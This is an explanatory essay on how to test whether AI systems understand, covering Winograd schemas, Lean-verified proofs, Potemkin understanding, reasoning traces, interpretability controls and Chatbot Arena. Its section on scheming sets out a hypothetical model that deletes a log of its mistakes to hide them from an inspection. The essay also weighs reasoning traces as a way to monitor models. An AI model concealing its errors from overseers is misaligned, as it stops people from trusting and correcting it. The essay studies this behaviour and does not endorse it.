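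With two possible answers, a program that guesses will average 50%. On the original set of 285 examples, it will nearly always score between 44% and 56%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018. A year later RoBERTa, a language model further trained for such problems, scored 90.1%, about as well as people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accept that machines have beaten the challenge.

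Few people took this as proof that RoBERTa had common sense. Some of the sentences contained clues that Levesque had hoped to exclude. For example, a sentence might say that a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner has to "get it removed". People talk about removing fallen trees more often than roofs, so a program could correctly pick the tree as the meaning of "it" using only data on which words tend to occur together.

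Pairing the sentences guards against the simplest shortcuts. A program that ignored the changed word would give the same answer to both sentences, so it would score 50% and never get a whole pair right. RoBERTa got 90.1% of its answers correct, so it must have got both sentences right in at least about 80% of the pairs. It was evidently responding to the changed word, but the score doesn't show whether it used anything like knowledge of suitcases or subtler patterns in its training text.

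*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares this weakness to that of the Turing test. Some researchers have suggested making programs choose the correct explanation from a list, but such questions are harder to write. Asking a program to explain its answer in its own words would reveal more, but someone would then have to judge the explanation.

### Problems without a published answer

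An answer key is also much less useful if the machine has seen the answers. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that the model had found existing answers on the internet, and that Weil deleted the post. The mistake was to treat finding a published solution as the same ability as solving the problem, rather than to read too much sense into the solutions.

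Examiners can avoid this by writing new questions or using problems that nobody has solved. They then need a way to recognise a correct answer without knowing it beforehand, which is easy for some tasks. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, an examiner can run a sorting program and check whether the lists come out in order.

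Running a program tests it only on the cases the examiner tries. A program might sort 100 lists correctly and fail on the next, and a machine given those 100 lists in advance could write a program that just printed the answers. A valid mathematical proof that a program is correct covers every case.

### A proof that software can check

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. According to the conjecture, waves can focus very strongly, but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at the worst one. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and implies two other well-known conjectures. Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18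 October and had a version the next day in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose for other experts, who fill in the steps the author leaves out. A generous expert may fill in a step that doesn't work. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

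Lean makes the author supply every step, or call on an automatic procedure that supplies it. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. The proof has to define "even" as "twice some whole number".
2. It calls the two numbers 2*m* and 2*n*.
3. It has to supply a whole number that gives the sum when doubled, which is *m* + *n*.
4. Lean checks that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) follows from the rules of arithmetic.

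If the author supplies *m* + *n* + 1 instead, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive the accompanying explanation. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, and Lean rejects it if any one of them is wrong. An invalid proof has almost no chance of acceptance, so by Bayes' rule, acceptance is extremely strong evidence that a proof is valid. Scientific American, reporting on another OpenAI proof, wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

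People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, because a valid proof of a badly translated conjecture proves something else. They also have to notice which claims the software has checked. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a case from December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many, but the accepted proof establishes only one.

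Lean had checked the results in mathematics and computer science in the October announcement. A third result, on the mathematical existence of the theory that physicists use for quarks, went to a group of experts for review, according to Yang. The evidence for that result therefore still depended on careful readers.

### What the proof shows about the machine

The local smoothing proof shows that OpenAI's system could solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 35 years. A generous reading of the system's output can't explain this, and the system couldn't have copied the proof because no general proof existed.

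Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, raised a different doubt about results OpenAI had released earlier that month. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he complained that the company hadn't disclosed its procedure or how often the system failed. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or only "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain".

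If only one of a system's 10,000 attempts at a proof is valid, the failures show that the system is unreliable, but they don't make that proof any less valid. Racter's editor, by contrast, could make random sentences look inspired by printing only the best ones, so much of their apparent quality came from his taste. No realistic number of random attempts would produce a proof this long, so the system must have had some effective way of searching. But Marcus is right that success in a field with an automatic checker doesn't show how well a system would do in a field without one.

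If using concepts correctly to reach new conclusions is enough for understanding, the proof is strong evidence of it, at least for this subject. It won't satisfy philosophers who also require conscious experience. Lean checks every step by following rules, and nobody thinks it understands waves. People disagree about whether a system could also find such a proof without understanding it.

A proof can be correct without mathematicians understanding it. Henry Yuen had been interested since 2016 in a problem about quantum games that an OpenAI model later solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the proof is correct but expects to need time to digest it, and he calls the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI describes its October manuscripts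 as "a form of raw research data", which it asked outside experts to help turn into scientific understanding.

Some mathematicians now use the models for this as well. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a race to simplify another OpenAI proof, which showed that Landau–Siegel zeros, troublesome exceptions in number theory, don't exist. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version by talking to an OpenAI model and said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, used AI to shorten the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, of the University of New South Wales, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

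Kerr's method resembles the oral examination that Turing described, but it guards better against bluffing, because an explanation that only sounds deep will fail when he tries to build a proof from it. His success is therefore evidence that the model can explain a proof, not just produce one, although he may have repaired some weak explanations without noticing.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

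A machine can also answer a question about a concept correctly and then misuse that concept. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built. They point out that a few "keystone" questions are enough to test people's understanding of a concept because hardly anyone who answers them correctly misunderstands it. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, and its correct answers would then be much weaker evidence of understanding.

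The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to recognise examples, produce their own, or edit a text so that it became an example. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, GPT-4o correctly answered no.

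After models defined a concept correctly, their average failure rate was 55% for recognising examples of it and 40% for each of the other two tasks. Recognising an example is a yes-or-no question, and the researchers scaled the rate so that guessing would count as 100%. The models therefore gave wrong answers in roughly 28% of cases, which is still a lot given that they had just defined the concept.

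People make such mistakes too. A psychology student can define a bias perfectly and still show it. The argument holds only if people make these mistakes much less often than the models did, which is plausible for rhymes but less obvious for biases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

The experiment gives a good reason not to infer that a model understands a concept because it can define it. It counts much less against evidence that the model can use the concept, because Lean would reject a proof that misapplied one of its own definitions. A model that handles waves correctly could still handle rhymes badly, so a proof is evidence of understanding only in the area it covers.

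### Reading a model's reasoning

Even when software can check an answer, people may read too much into the text that comes before it. Many language models first write a long passage of working that sounds like someone thinking aloud and can include remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling these passages "thoughts" or "reasoning traces", arguing that such names encourage users to treat the text as showing how the model reached its answer.

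*Beyond Semantics* (2025), a related paper by Kambhampati's group, tested how much the content of a trace matters. The researchers trained small networks, of the same general type as language models, to find routes through mazes. Each training example listed the steps of a standard search algorithm, followed by the route. A program could therefore check both whether a network's route worked and whether the steps it printed were valid.

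Networks trained on correct steps sometimes printed invalid ones and still found a correct route. The researchers then trained other networks on traces unrelated to the mazes they accompanied. These networks did about as well as the first group, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of problem. The mismatched traces were like Garfinkel's random answers, in that any connection a reader found between a trace and its maze would have come from the reader.

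Small networks that solve mazes may differ from large models that write in English. *Beyond Semantics* accepts that traces help performance and that researchers may be able to explain how by studying the network itself, but it calls relying on reading traces to monitor a model "unwise" where safety is critical. That is sensible advice against relying on traces alone, but a monitor can catch some bad behaviour from an imperfect record. If a model writes that it will delete a file before doing so, the text gives a useful warning.

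*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that the text is an important part of the process that produces the answer, and that people can sometimes read it as a series of logical steps, but it denies that the text faithfully explains the underlying calculation. On this view, the text stores intermediate results for the model to use later, much as someone's scribbled notes can be essential to a calculation without explaining how they did it.

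A researcher can test a reading by changing the text. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 = 408 and appears to use this to work out a bill. If the researcher changes 408 to 418 and lets the model continue, the total should rise by 10. If it stays the same, the model either didn't use that line or corrected it somewhere else. In Zhao's experiment, GPT-5's explanations of its verdicts often didn't match what had influenced them, which is another reason to test such readings instead of trusting them.

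### Features in untrained networks

Researchers also try to understand a model by looking inside it, often with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks the network's internal activity into thousands of "features", each active for only a few inputs. If a feature is most active on contracts and court judgments, a researcher might label it "legal language". To label features in bulk, researchers have one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which passages will activate it. A feature gets a high score if the predictions are accurate.

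Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the method to networks with random internal settings, which had never learned anything from text. Their features received scores broadly similar to those from trained networks.

The descriptions may have been true. A random network still passes on information about its input, so one of its features may respond to the word "court". But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned the concept of law, or that it used the feature to do anything. Unlike accurate predictions about when a feature is active, a comparison with an untrained network can rule out this mistake. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the same question by comparing sparse autoencoders with random baselines.

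Despite this result, some features in a trained network may still be meaningful. Researchers can look for features that appear only after training and test whether switching one on or off changes what the model writes in the way they would expect from its label.

### Scheming models and signing apes

Researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether AI systems "scheme", that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They criticise the earlier work for attributing too many human traits to the animals, relying on anecdotes and lacking a strong theory, and urge researchers studying scheming to avoid the same faults.

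The chimpanzee Washoe famously signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or she may have named the water and then the bird. We can't tell which from a single report, though the first explanation is more appealing.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace and his team taught about 125 signs to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who often combined them in a fairly regular order. Terrace at first took this as evidence of grammar. When he studied videotapes, he found that Nim's teachers had often made the same signs just before Nim did. The extra signs in Nim's longer combinations were also mostly repeats. The longest had 16 signs, nearly all of which were "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in various orders. In 1979 Terrace and his colleagues concluded that they had no good evidence that Nim could make a sentence.

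Other ape researchers objected that about 60 people had taught Nim, many of them by drilling him in a bare classroom. A later study found that he signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation. Washoe's trainers had tested her with pictures that the person recording her signs couldn't see. The results were good evidence that she could name things, but the test didn't check whether she could make sentences.

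The comparison with chimpanzee research fits AI research best where a claim depends on one striking transcript. But language models are easier to study than chimpanzees, because researchers can keep a complete record, run the same scenario thousands of times and change one detail. Suppose a model deletes a log of its mistakes in 30% of runs where someone is going to inspect the log. If it also deletes the log in 29% of runs without an inspection, it is probably not trying to hide anything. If it deletes the log in only 2% of runs without an inspection, concealment becomes a much more plausible explanation.

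People who study scheming can also reply that a false alarm and a missed danger have different consequences. Deleting a log does harm whatever the reason. That justifies taking precautions before anyone knows whether the model was scheming, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for scheming. Why the model deleted the log still matters for predicting what it will do next.

### Voting for the better answer

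Developers also compare language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a company, though the style of a reply can still sway them.

In August 2024 the site's organisers estimated how much an answer's length and formatting affected the votes, and found that length had the largest effect. When they adjusted for both, the smaller models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment isn't perfect, because extra length sometimes makes an answer better.

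A model's rank can depend heavily on which version people vote on. Meta tuned an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation, and in April 2025 it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked about 32nd.

### Controls, hidden sources and predictions

The random networks and the mismatched maze traces served as controls, as ELIZA did in the Turing tests. A good control should resemble the real thing in everything except the property being tested. Readers could easily tell a string of random letters from a reasoning trace, so rating the letters lower would be little evidence of how well they had understood the trace.

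The people who judge the results also shouldn't know which source produced them. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst studied Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been stopping in response to the questioner's small, unintended movements. A transcript can't respond to a reader's cues, but a reader who knows that it came from an advanced model may try harder to find sense in it.

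Researchers should also write down what they expect before they look. Suppose someone examines 20 unrelated patterns in a model's output, and each has a 5% chance of looking striking by accident. The chance that at least one will look striking is about 64%. If the researcher has named one pattern in advance, the chance that it will look striking by accident is 5%.

An experiment on reasoning traces could combine these precautions. Researchers would read traces from maze problems and predict which way each route turns next. Half of the traces would come from other mazes, and the researchers wouldn't know which. If they predicted correctly 80% of the time with the matching traces and 50% with the others, the matching traces would contain information that people could read. If the figures were 80% and 78%, the researchers would be learning almost nothing from the traces, even if the traces seemed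 to make sense.
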